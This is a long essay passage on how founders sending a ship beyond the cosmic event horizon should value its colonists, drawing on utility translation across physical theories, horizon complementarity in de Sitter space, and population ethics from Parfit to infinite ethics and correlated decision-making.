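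The farther colony has no such pair of broadcasts. If its chance of thriving is 30 percent, home starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about its fate, and no amount of silence reduces that. Redundancy would require the uncertainty to fall close to zero. Because the theorem works in both directions, without redundancy home's observations cannot provide a guarantee of this kind. The model with the single state "gone" is an example of what can happen without one.

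The founders could still have a guarantee that their concept of thriving will carry over into a new theory. Suppose they divide records from 1,000 settlements near home into two halves. Each half shows much the same pattern in how hunger, illness or tyranny affects people, and that pattern explains what the halves have in common. The pattern is therefore approximately a natural latent, and a new theory that explains the records must contain it. The founders can then recognise a thriving settlement in the new theory's terms, provided the theory describes the distant galaxy at all, which is still not guaranteed.

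Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation makes this division more explicit. It sorts latent variables by which observations they help explain, which keeps facts about people everywhere separate from facts about one settlement. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that when two models do this perfectly, each variable in one is determined by the matching variable in the other together with the more widely shared variables above it. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result. But a fact about only the farther colony does not help explain anything observed at home, so the condensation theorem does not cover it either.

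One way around this is to include variables that nobody at home can observe. *condensation and relevance* notes that two agents need only agree that the variables they start from exist, and need not observe them directly. The founders could start from the readings of two hospitals in the farther colony. If the old and new models both contain these readings and give them the same probabilities, and each reading reveals whether the colony is thriving, the guarantee applies even beyond the horizon. Matching a few instrument readings between the models is easier than matching everything the founders value. But the theorem doesn't help them make that match, and they can't make it if the new model has only the single state "gone", because that model contains no hospitals.

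The theorem also assumes that the two models agree exactly about the observables. *natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* identifies this as a weakness, because the guarantee can fail when the models' predictions agree only approximately. People usually adopt a new physical theory because it predicts some things differently, so the founders would need to choose observables for which the old and new theories make the same predictions.

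### Ways to break the tie

Where structure and observations don't determine the match, the founders need another reason to prefer one translation, and they could look at how each state came about. As long as home keeps a record of which ship it launched, even the smallest predictive model has a separate "gone" state for each ship, because reading the record gives different results after different launches. If the founders gave the better ship a 60 percent chance of success and the ordinary one 30 percent, they can value these two states at 60 and 30 units. This is Hibbard's way of scoring a history, with the chances taken from the old model. It works only while someone keeps the old model and the launch records.

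Causal history does less to correct inverted values, because one launch can lead to either fate. Rosas and colleagues study models that we can run backwards to find out how something went wrong. This requires that we can infer as much about the previous state from the present state and the latest action as from the whole record of actions. Our three-state model does not meet this condition. If the colony is dead now, the previous state could have been "dies" or "home", depending on when the ship left. Adding the time since launch to each state fixes this, but both fates then trace back to the same ship at home. To tell the fates apart, the founders need a more detailed model of the voyage that includes events the new physics also describes, such as a meteor strike.

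Similarity to people nearby is more useful. Hibbard proposes defining a utility function by specifications, such as descriptions, images or sounds, which the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. The founders could base their specification of a thriving colony on settlements they know, where people eat, talk and raise children. If the new model describes distant people in the same terms as nearby ones, the agent can then tell which of *X* and *Y* is the thriving colony, whatever the odds of each. This would have prevented the inversion when the chance of success rose from 30 to 70 percent. It doesn't work with the bare three-state model, where *X* and *Y* have no inner detail to compare.

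Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. It may also match the wrong thing. After a billion years the colonists may live in ways unlike anything near home, and a specification based on present-day towns could overlook a flourishing society and pick out a well-kept museum instead. The founders can reduce this risk by specifying what they care about in their neighbours, such as being free from pain, and leaving out what the neighbours look like.

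Simplicity supports the same choice if the model also contains people nearby. An inverted translation then has to count thriving as good near home and bad beyond the horizon. Like the deletion rule, that exception takes extra bits to state, so if we give shorter translations more weight, as we did with programs, the founders far more likely meant the uniform translation. In the three-state model, simplicity doesn't favor either translation, because swapping two states is no more complicated than leaving them alone.

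The merged model has the fewest states, but that does not necessarily make it the simplest, because a model with few states can still have a long description. The merged model keeps only what home can observe, so it needs an extra rule to leave out the colonists. This argument assumes that the laws of physics describe both sides of the horizon. It would fail under horizon complementarity, the proposal that a complete physical description covers only what one observer can reach, because the laws would then not cover the colonists and no extra rule would be needed.

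## If physics describes only what one observer can reach

If horizon complementarity is right, and a complete description covers only the region that one observer can both affect and observe, the phrase "the colonists beyond the horizon" may not refer to what the founders thought it did.

### A horizon with a temperature

The proposal grew out of a result that Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking published in 1977. Hawking had already shown that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. He and Gibbons found that a cosmological event horizon should do so too. They worked with de Sitter space, a universe that contains a cosmological constant and nothing else, which ours will come to resemble if dark energy stays constant. An observer there sees radiation with a temperature of

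*T* = *ħc* / (2π*kR*),

where *R* is the radius of the horizon, *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, puts this at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero for our universe. The typical wavelength is about eight times the radius of the horizon, so nobody can expect to measure it.

The horizon is much hotter for anything that hovers close to it. A thermometer held at a fixed distance from home, a thousandth of a millimetre short of the horizon, would read about 90 degrees Celsius. But a ship coasting through the same place would not be heated.

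Gibbons and Hawking also gave the horizon an entropy proportional to its area. A system with entropy *S* has roughly e^*S* possible microscopic states, and for our universe *S* is around 10¹²². *An Algebra of Observables for de Sitter Space* (Chandrasekaran, Longo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two interpretations of these states. They could be the possible states of whatever is hidden beyond the horizon, in which case the theory could still include the colonists. Or they could be all the possible states of the observer's own region, including the horizon, in which case the theory may need nothing else.

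We can't tell from the radiation which idea is right. *Cosmological horizons radiate* (2021) derives the same formula for any flat expanding space, including universes where the radiating horizon is not an event horizon. The case for the second idea comes mainly from black holes.

### Two descriptions that we must not add together

Suppose a book falls into a black hole, which then slowly evaporates into radiation. Quantum theory does not allow information to disappear, so the radiation should contain the book's information in scrambled form. But someone who falls in beside the book should find it intact, because nothing in the space around them marks the horizon. Quantum theory also forbids copying an unknown state, so the information can't be in both places.

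In 1993, Susskind, Thorlacius and Uglum proposed a solution in *The Stretched Horizon and Black Hole Complementarity*. They assume that a distant observer can describe the whole process with ordinary quantum theory, that familiar equations work well outside the horizon, and that the black hole's entropy determines its number of states. They then show that if one quantum state covered both the inside and the outside, the inside could not depend on what had fallen in, so something would have to wipe the book blank before it crossed the horizon.

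They conclude that there is no such joint state. Only a "superobserver" outside our universe could use one, since nobody inside the black hole can report to anyone outside. For the distant observer, the horizon acts as a hot membrane with an electrical resistivity of 377 ohms, which absorbs the book and later re-emits its information. The person who falls in encounters no membrane. Each description is complete and already includes the book, so anyone who adds them together counts the book twice.

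Physicists still disagree about this idea, called black hole complementarity. In 2012 Joseph Polchinski and three colleagues argued that it fails because someone could collect the early radiation and then carry it into the black hole. *Observer complementarity for black holes and holography* (2025) notes that a later approach, which did without complementarity, cannot explain what happens inside a black hole that has evaporated completely. The paper therefore revives complementarity in a new mathematical form.

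### One patch as the whole description

Dyson, Lindesay and Susskind (2002), in *Is There Really a de Sitter/CFT Duality*, extend the principle to de Sitter space. An observer there can describe the surroundings as a sealed, warm cavity that never loses information. An observer at home would say that the farther ship never leaves this cavity and that the hot horizon scrambles it, while the passengers would say that they travel on and notice nothing unusual.

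*Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, by Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, gives a more radical version, in which the theory of an observer's region "makes reference to no other region". In *Positive Vacuum Energy and the N-bound*, Bousso calls this region a causal diamond and says a fundamental theory should describe any causal diamond, but only one at a time.

If home's diamond begins on launch day, it contains exactly the events that people at home can both affect and later see. The nearer colony is inside it for only its first 14.3 billion years, and the farther colony is never inside. Starting the diamond at the Big Bang would not change this, because the farther galaxy leaves it 7.5 billion years before the ship lands.

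Bousso built on the physicist Tom Banks's proposal that a universe with a cosmological constant has only a finite number of possible states, and that this number determines the constant. If so, theories with infinitely many states cannot describe our universe. But Banks accepts in *My Personal History With the Quantum Theory of de Sitter Space* (2023) that even finite models contain much that no experiment could check. So the fact that we cannot observe the colonists is a weak reason for leaving them out.

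These ideas are much more speculative than the horizon's temperature. *A Framework for the Landscape* presents the claim that physics within one patch is self-contained as fairly uncontroversial. A stronger claim is that whatever lies behind the horizon is the same thing as the scrambled information in front of it. The best support for that comes from string theory in universes with a negative cosmological constant, but ours appears to be positive. *Algebras, Regions, and Observers* (2023) describes it as quite unclear whether an exact quantum theory of de Sitter space makes sense.

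*Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time* explains that the one-patch view also conflicts with inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded at enormous speed, because inflation's success depends partly on the vast volumes it creates. On this view, the patch is also a sealed cavity with finitely many states, so it returns close to its earlier states again and again, after times of around e^*S*. Colonies like the founders' would then form by chance infinitely often, whether or not anyone launched a ship. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind themselves think their assumptions lead to deep paradoxes. Maggiani's remedy is to stop trusting the standard model of cosmology over such long times.

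### Putting the observer into the equations

Physicists have recently studied what an observer in such a universe could measure. In a theory of gravity, moving everything in an observer's patch forward in time by the same amount changes only the description, so it must leave any measurable quantity the same. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that in a patch without an observer, only constants meet this requirement. They therefore add an observer with a clock. The strength of a field when the clock reads noon, for example, stays the same because the clock moves along with everything else. Anything that tells time can be the observer, and they suggest our small group of galaxies as an example.

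The quantities measurable at home form the same mathematical structure whether or not there is another observer beyond the horizon. This resembles the earlier result that predictions at home are the same whether the colonies are thriving or have vanished, and it gives no reason to think the colonists are absent. Chandrasekaran and colleagues find the whole of de Sitter space easier to describe with a second observer beyond the horizon, and they offer only a conjecture for the case without one.

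Observers matter even more in a closed universe, whose space is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a sphere. Several arguments suggest that quantum gravity allows such a universe only one state. If so, nothing about it could be different, including whether a colony thrives. *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe* (2025) avoids this result by treating an observer separately from everything else, but the observer's entropy limits how many states are possible. *On observers in holographic maps* (2025) compares this rule with another that gives a different number of states.

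*It from Bit* (2026) takes the single state to mean that nobody can stand outside a closed universe and watch it. On that reading, the single state does not make the colonists' lives any less varied for them. *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026) studies a simplified model that must contain something that plays the observer's role. According to *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026), the many proposed rules largely agree in their mathematics, but physicists have not settled what kind of thing the observer is. We also don't know whether our universe is closed.

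### The case that the far side is just as real

*De Sitter Space as a Tensor Network* (2017) contrasts the one-patch picture, which it calls the local view, with a global view in which different regions exist independently and a full description needs infinitely many states. Cosmologists ordinarily take the global view of distant galaxies.

Observers have equal standing in the global view. The region beyond home's horizon is at the centre of somebody else's patch, and the colonists have as much reason as people at home to call their own patch the whole universe. Complementarity also does not imply that anything happens to the colonists, since one of its assumptions is that travellers cross a horizon unharmed.

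The local view also makes the contents of the present depend on the future. If dark energy thins out after the farther ship lands, home has no event horizon and the colonists were in its patch all along, but not if dark energy stays constant. *Lectures on string theory and cosmology* describes a related paradox. Suppose an object approaches the horizon, and home gets the object's information back as radiation. If the cosmological constant then switches off, the object itself can return, giving home a second copy of the same information.

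These are good reasons to prefer the global view, but they don't refute the local one. A correct theory of quantum gravity could explain why the paradox never arises, so the founders should consider what they would do if the local view were right.

### Looking for the colonists at the horizon

The founders originally calculated that launching is worth 20 units. If they adopt a one-patch theory, they could treat the colonists as identical to the scrambled state of home's horizon.

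*A Framework for the Landscape* shows how such a translation would work for a black hole. Let *Q* be some quantity behind the horizon, such as the angle at which two particles bounce off each other. Ordinary physics, represented by *U*, lets us trace *Q* back to a time before the particles fell in. We then run the result forward using *S*, which here stands for the outside observer's complete account of how the black hole forms and evaporates. This gives

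*Q*′ = *S*† *U Q U*† *S*,

where the dagger marks the reverse of a step. *Q*′ is a quantity in the outside radiation that contains the same information as *Q*. *The Multiverse Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2011) adds that its possible values have the same probabilities.

If the founders could do this for the colonists' welfare, launching would still be worth 20. Because the translation goes through the past that both descriptions share, it also could not swap a thriving colony for a dead one, as matching states by structure alone sometimes did. But nobody knows *S* for a universe whose cosmological constant lasts forever. *A Framework for the Landscape* applies its cosmological version only to observers whose region ends up with a cosmological constant of zero.

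Nobody at home could read the scrambled state, either. *Chaos and complementarity in de Sitter space* (2020) explains that decoding even one bit would require collecting radiation with half the horizon's entropy. A patch can hold at most a third of the horizon's entropy, because anything more would collapse into a black hole. The paper notes that disturbing de Sitter space can change this.

The founders could easily leave the colonists out by mistake. If they value only large-scale features of the horizon, such as its area or temperature, a thriving colony and a ruined one of the same mass get the same score, because only the exact microscopic state distinguishes them.

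They could also count the colonists twice. If they value both the colonists' lives and the scrambled version at home, they will value a flourishing colony at 200 units instead of 100. They would then give up 10 units to launch a ship with a 7 percent chance of success, expecting to gain 4 units when they should expect to lose 3. If a thousand other civilisations are out of contact with the colony, each has a scrambled version at its own horizon, and someone who added all of them would count every colonist 1,001 times.

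### Valuing the colonists in their own patch

The founders could instead use the colonists' own description, in which the colonists are ordinary people with houses and hospitals. Bousso's version allows this, because the theory has to describe any patch, taken one at a time. *The Anthropic Landscape of String Theory* warns that we cannot combine the patches into a global description without changing the rules of quantum mechanics. But founders whose utility is a sum don't need to combine them. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so they can calculate the expected value of lives at home in their own description and of lives in the colony in the colonists' description, then add the results.

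The founders have to avoid double counting where the patches overlap. Suppose the ship's cost of 10 units falls on workers at home before the launch. The crew leaves from the same shipyard, so the workers appear in both patches. Adding the totals for both patches would subtract the 10 units twice and lower the value of launching from 20 to 10. *Holographic Space-time from the Big Bang to the de Sitter era* (2008) gives each observer a separate set of states but treats the overlap between two observers as the same for both. The founders can similarly count each person once, however many patches that person appears in.

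Some goals do need a joint description. Suppose the founders want at least one of the two civilisations to survive, and home has a 50 percent chance of surviving and the colony 30 percent. The chance that at least one survives could be from 50 to 80 percent, depending on how the two fates are correlated. Susskind and colleagues say that correlations across a black hole's horizon have no operational meaning. If the same is true here, the theory doesn't determine the chance that at least one survives. Founders who care about the average life in the universe face a similar difficulty.

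### Concluding that nobody is there

Finally, the founders could decide that home's patch is all there is, and so there are no longer any colonists to care about. The launch is then worth −10, as it would be if the ship were destroyed on the way.

This conclusion goes further than complementarity. Under complementarity, no single description covers both home and the colony, but the colony can still have its own. The conclusion also depends on where the person drawing it will be. A founder who stays behind would say the voyage produces nobody worth counting, while one who boards the ship would expect to meet the colonists. If every isolated civilisation reasoned like the founder who stays, each would count only its own members, although the same physics describes them all.

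The founders may still think there is some chance, *p*, that this conclusion is right. If the colonists otherwise count once each, the expected utility of launching is

(1 − *p*) × 20 + *p* × (−10) = 20 − 30*p*.

At a *p* of 20 percent, launching is worth 14 units. Launching is worthwhile unless *p* is above two thirds, and a value that high is hard to justify while physicists still doubt that an exact quantum theory of de Sitter space exists.

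## How much people out of contact should count

Launching is worth 20 units only if the founders give the colonists' lives their full value. Founders who are sure the colonists will exist might still count them for less because they are far away, or because nobody at home will ever deal with them again.

It is easy to confuse the claim that the colonists' lives have value with the claim that their fate makes a founder's own life go better or worse. If a daughter died where her parent could never find out, she would still have lost her life, even if the parent's life went no worse.

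### Whether the colony's fate can be good or bad for a founder

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares several theories of what makes a person's life go best. Preference-Hedonism counts only what people can notice in their own experience, and an experience is good for them if they want it while they have it. Under the Unrestricted Desire-Fulfilment Theory, a person's life goes better whenever something they want comes true, even if they never find out. The Success Theory counts only desires about the person's own life.

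Parfit tests these theories by imagining a chance meeting with a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, then forgets the meeting. Much later, the stranger is cured. The unrestricted theory implies that the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood calls this the problem of remote desires. People want so many things, in so many places, that much of what they want doesn't affect their own well-being.

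In a second case, a parent in exile can never hear from their children again. If an avalanche kills one of the children, this is not bad for the parent under the Success Theory, because the desire for your children to live well is about their lives, not your own. But if the children's lives go badly partly because of mistakes the parent made in raising them, the parent has failed at something they wanted, which was to be a successful parent. Under the Success Theory, this makes the parent's life worse, even though they will never know it.

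We can apply the same test to two people at home who both want the colony to thrive. One had no part in the launch. The other designed the ship's water filter and wanted above all to do that job well. The filter fails and the colonists die, but neither person knows.

| Theory | Effect on the well-wisher's life | Effect on the engineer's life |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-Hedonism | None | None |
| Unrestricted Desire-Fulfilment Theory | Worse | Worse |
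| Success Theory | None | Worse |

Even if the filter fails on landing day, the engineer will have been dead for billions of years. Parfit thinks this makes no difference, because death only guarantees that the engineer will never learn of the failure, and the exile was harmed without knowing it. Some philosophers disagree. Heathwood describes a theory by Mark Overvold that counts a desire only if what the person wants cannot be true at a time when they don't exist. A colony can thrive long after its founders die, so the theory excludes their desire for it to thrive.

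Heathwood objects to both restrictions. A team's win seems good for a fan, even though the fan's desire for it is not about the fan's own life. The well-wisher at home is much like a fan, so the Success Theory may wrongly imply that the colony's fate makes no difference to the well-wisher. According to Heathwood, the problem of remote desires still has no generally accepted solution.

The founders can decide about the launch without knowing which theory of their own welfare is right, because nearly all the value of launching is in the colonists' lives. Suppose ten thousand people worked on the ship, and a thriving colony would add as much to each of their lives as a whole extra good life. If one unit is the welfare of a million good lives, that comes to 0.01 units, compared with 100 for the colonists.

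The colonists would not exist without the launch, which raises the question of whether it benefits them. The usual objection is that never existing would not have been worse for them. Parfit accepts this, but argues that we can still defensibly say that being brought into existence is good for someone whose life is worth living. If saving a person's life just after it started benefited them, it is hard to deny that starting it did too. On this view, the launch is good for the colonists, although cancelling it would not be bad for anyone. Founders who reject this view can still think that a future with flourishing colonists is better than one without them.

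### Distance, lost contact and family

Suppose someone thinks a life's moral weight should halve with every billion light years of distance. At a comoving distance of 10 billion light years, a colonist counts for about a thousandth as much as a neighbour. But by the time the farther ship lands, expansion has stretched the ordinary distance to 26.6 billion light years. By that measure, the colonist counts for about a hundred-millionth as much, and for less every year after that, even though the colony has stayed in place and a toothache there hurts just as much.

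Loss of contact is no better as a reason for discounting. People at home can see only the nearer colony's first 14.3 billion years. If people counted for less when out of contact, two babies born minutes apart in the same hospital, on either side of that cutoff, would differ in moral importance. Yet they would be equally important for an observer in a neighbouring galaxy who could still see both.

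Distance usually makes it harder to know what people need and whether our help will work. The founders have already allowed for this by giving the colony only a 30 percent chance of flourishing, which makes launching worth 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20. If they also cut the colonists' weight to 30 percent because their fate is uncertain, they would count the same uncertainty twice. Launching would then be worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 − 10, or −1, and they would keep the ship at home.

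Another possible reason for discounting is that we owe more to people with whom we cooperate, and the colonists can do nothing for home in return. This might explain why the founders owe them no share of next year's taxes, but it would not justify leaving a bomb on board, because our duty not to harm people does not depend on what they can do for us.

Special ties can also make a person count for more. Most of us would expect parents who stay behind to care more about their daughter on the ship than about the rest of the crew, and to go on doing so after her messages stop. Parfit's exile has this kind of concern for children who are out of reach. Because the ship travels at nearly the speed of light, the daughter ages very little and could still be alive when it lands, 15.9 billion years after her parents said goodbye. Her parents can act on their concern only while they can still prepare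 the ship or send her something useful.

Parfit argues that ordinary morality, under which parents should put their own children first, can defeat its own aims. Suppose two pairs of parents, each with a child among the passengers, can pay for either medicine for their own child or a shared hospital. The medicine is worth 3 to their own child, while each pair's payment toward the hospital is worth 2 to each child. Whatever the other pair does, buying medicine is better for their own child. But if both pairs buy medicine, each child gets 3, and if both pay for the hospital, each gets 4. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, strongly disputes Parfit's broader case for a more impersonal morality.

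The example shows that parents should sometimes coordinate, which they can do while still caring most about their own children. It gives no reason to care less about other people's children. Family feeling can support only a small part of the colony's value anyway. Nobody at home has a close relative among the people who will live there a billion years after the landing, so if those people count at all, they must count as strangers.

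### Strangers who can tip an average

Nothing the founders do can affect strangers in a galaxy 20 billion light years away. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. The strangers add the same amount to that sum whatever the founders choose, so they don't affect the ranking, and the founders' choice can't show how much they care about them. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by welfare per person, so counting the strangers can reverse which option ranks higher.

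Suppose 10 people live at home with a welfare of 6 each, and a launch would add 10 colonists with a welfare of 4 each without making anyone worse off. There are also 80 strangers.

| Strangers' welfare | Total without the colony | Total with it | Average without the colony | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 140 | 180 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 9 each | 780 | 820 | 8.67 | 8.20 |

Launching always adds 40 to the total. It raises the average if the strangers are badly off and lowers it if they are well off.

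Parfit considers this kind of result absurd. If we judge by the average quality of life, having a child today is more likely to be wrong if the ancient Egyptians lived very well, yet "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant" to whether we have children. Parfit also imagines two groups with good lives who do not know of each other and cannot communicate, like people on either side of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, and argues that the second group's existence cannot make things worse merely by lowering the average. Home and the farther colony are in much the same position as these groups once the ship is out of contact.

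Someone who judges outcomes by average wellbeing could leave some people out of the average. If we count only people who live after we act, we could improve the outcome by killing everyone except the best-off. If we count everyone alive now or later, a disease that makes every nation but the happiest die out can improve the outcome, even if it leaves the survivors slightly worse off. The founders could instead average over the people they can affect. But about three galaxies leave the affectable universe every year, so the value of a launch could change just because some happy people had moved out of reach.

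None of these restrictions deals with a case Parfit calls Hell Three. In this case, nearly everyone's life is much worse than nothing, and any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. Suppose everyone at home has a welfare of −10, and there are no strangers or we leave them out of the average. Adding an equal number of colonists at −9 raises the average to −9.5, so on the average view the founders should create these miserable colonists.

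Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show what happens when the unaffected population is very large. If *N* people have an average welfare of *c*, adding *n* people with an average of *w* changes the overall average by

*n*(*w* − *c*) / (*N* + *n*).

When *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator of this fraction is almost the same for every option, so we can rank the options by *n*(*w* − *c*). Critical-level utilitarianism ranks them the same way. On that view, each new life adds its welfare minus a fixed threshold, which here is the average welfare of the strangers.

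Tarsney and Thomas give an example with ten billion people, which we can scale down to ten, each with a welfare of 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or leave them alone and add 20 people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, average welfare is 2 in the first case and 1.33 in the second, so the average view favours the improvement. If there are also 100 unaffected strangers with a welfare of 0, the averages are 0.18 and 0.31, so it favours adding people. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real number of unaffected people and animals is plausibly far greater than the number who will ever live within our reach. Average utilitarians might then have to care about population size almost as much as total utilitarians do.

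This makes the average view easier to apply, because the founders no longer need to know how many strangers there are. They still need to know how well the strangers live, so it does not answer Parfit's objection. Some other views do worse, including one that gives each person less weight the more people are worse off than they are. That view has a result Tarsney and Thomas call "crazy": with enough strangers in the background, adding one excellent life, slightly worse than the best stranger's, can be so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

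### What it costs to ignore the strangers

Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* extends Parfit's objection to cover events in distant galaxies and states the principle behind it, that adding the same events to two outcomes never changes how they rank. If the events added to both outcomes are the strangers' lives, the strangers cannot affect which option is better. Together with a few other common assumptions, such as that it does not matter which person has which level of welfare, the principle implies that the value of a world is a sum.

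Founders who accept this have to accept some uncomfortable conclusions about which populations are better. Under total utilitarianism, enough lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion superb ones, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Counting a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a critical level above zero avoids this, but then adding people whose lives are worth living but fall below that level can make things worse.

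Wilkinson is mainly interested in choices that involve risk. Keeping the ship at home saves 10 units for certain, while launching gives a 30 percent chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. A cautious founder might prefer the certain 10. But the founders are also very unsure of the strangers' total welfare. Suppose this uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, with a scale of at least 34 units. Then launching makes the world as a whole at least as likely to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. Launching is then said to stochastically dominate keeping the ship at home, and it is hard to see how keeping it at home could be better.

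If the strangers should make no difference to the choice, launching must also be better when there are no strangers. By the same argument, even a much smaller chance of a large enough benefit, such as one in a billion, would be better than saving a life for certain. Wilkinson calls this view fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives are worse, partly because they make our choices depend on remote events we cannot affect.

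The principle can't cover every risky background, though. Suppose the strangers play a game only if a coin lands heads, and the game pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. The founders can choose to play a game with the same payoffs and odds on heads or on tails, and these choices are equally good by themselves. If they choose heads, we can arrange the game so that both groups win the same amount. The combined result is then 0 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time, and so on. If they choose tails, the combined result is 2 half the time, and the other chances are the same. Tails is now clearly better, so the strangers' game affects which choice is better.

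Wilkinson therefore applies the principle only when the strangers' welfare is statistically independent of the results of our options. The colony may not meet this condition. If the founders learned that civilisations usually destroy themselves, they would lower their estimates of both the colonists' and the strangers' welfare. The restricted principle then doesn't determine whether the founders can ignore the strangers. Total utilitarians who maximise expected value can ignore them anyway, because the strangers add the same amount to every option, provided that amount is finite.

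### An infinite universe

If space goes on forever and people live throughout it, there may be infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Adding 20 units to an infinite total does not increase it, and a colony of any finite size does not change the average over infinitely many people. Both views then seem to imply that what the founders do makes no difference.

One proposal is to count only what we can causally affect. If dark energy stays constant, that is about 20 billion galaxies, which should contain only a finite amount of welfare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) that we cannot be certain our effects are finite. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that dark energy fades away. If it does, there is no event horizon, and a ship sent today could start a chain of settlements that eventually affects infinitely many people. Ten percent of an infinite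 benefit is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite harm. If infinite harm is also possible, the expected value is undefined.

Bostrom also worries that changes of this kind undermine the reasons people had for adding up welfare. Someone who counts everyone equally, wherever they live, has no obvious reason to give people zero weight because a signal cannot reach them.

The founders can avoid this second objection by comparing the two options person by person. They take each person's welfare if the ship leaves, subtract that person's welfare if it stays, and add up the differences. Launching does not affect strangers, so each stranger contributes zero, and the founders can count strangers equally and still get an answer. This works if they affect only finitely many people. But suppose an action makes infinitely many people 2 units better off and infinitely many others 1 unit worse off.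 The sum grows without limit if we count one loser for each winner, but falls without limit if we count three.

Wilkinson's thesis *Infinite aggregation* argues that theories that add up welfare can be extended to give plausible answers in a range of realistic cases, even in an infinite universe. A finite colony is among the easiest of these cases. The possibility of infinite effects is harder to handle. *On infinite ethics* describes two ways such effects could arise, one causal and the other requiring no signal to cross the horizon.

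### Choices as evidence about strangers

Suppose you play a game against an exact copy of yourself in another room. Each of you can cooperate or cheat. You do better by cheating whatever your copy does, but you both do better if you both cooperate than if you both cheat. Since your copy reasons as you do, your decision is strong evidence about your copy's decision. Douglas Hofstadter gave the name "superrationality" to the idea that you should therefore cooperate.

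*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies this idea to civilisations that can never contact one another. In a large enough universe, some of them will reason much as we do. If we care about what happens where they live, taking their values into account makes it more likely that they take ours into account.

Suppose people at home care most about art and a distant civilisation cares most about wild forests, wherever in the universe they are. Each can spend its resources on what it values, which it counts as worth 10 units, or produce something the other counts as worth 30. If home helps, it gets 30 when the others also help and 0 when they do not. If home spends the resources on itself, it gets 40 or 10. Let *p* be the probability that the others help given that home helps, and *q* the probability that they help given that home does not. Helping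 is then worth 30*p* and refusing is worth 10 + 30*q*, so helping is better if

*p* − *q* > 1/3.

With a *p* of 80 percent and a *q* of 30 percent, helping is worth 24 and refusing is worth 19.

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because home's choice has no effect on the others. The probability *r* that the others help is the same whichever option home picks, so refusing is worth 10 + 30*r* and helping is worth 30*r*, which is always 10 units less. On this view, someone who helps is acting to get good news about the distant civilisation, like a person who avoids the doctor so as not to hear about an illness. Evidential decision theorists reply that civilisations that reason causally will mostly be surrounded by others that refuse, and will end up with 10 units instead of 30.

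The founders' formula weighs each outcome by P(*w* | *a*). Causal decision theorists read this as the probability of *w* if the founders bring *a* about, so the strangers' term cancels. Evidential decision theorists read it as the probability of *w* given that the founders chose *a*, which may be evidence about what strangers like them have chosen. The strangers' term can then change with the launch, even though no signal ever reaches the strangers.

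*Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide* explains that, on Oesterheld's argument, an agent can have reason to help someone who can never repay it, because doing so makes it more likely that agents in a similar position will help the first agent. No one has to check who helped. By this reasoning, sending the farther colony a vaccine design is some evidence that older civilisations have sent useful things toward us.

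The argument's weak point is the correlation between our choices and those of other civilisations. An exact copy would almost certainly choose as we do, but a civilisation with a different biology and history might not. If the gap between *p* and *q* were less than a third, helping would be a mistake even by evidential standards. Home also has to guess what the others value. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on these problems up to 2025, but the organisation no longer treats the idea as a research priority.

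The correlation may not matter much for the launch itself. If similar founders everywhere launch when these founders do, the costs and benefits grow together, as they did with the 27 copies. But an infinite universe could contain infinitely many such founders. Counting only the people we can causally affect would exclude them, but it would also assume that the causal decision theorists are right.
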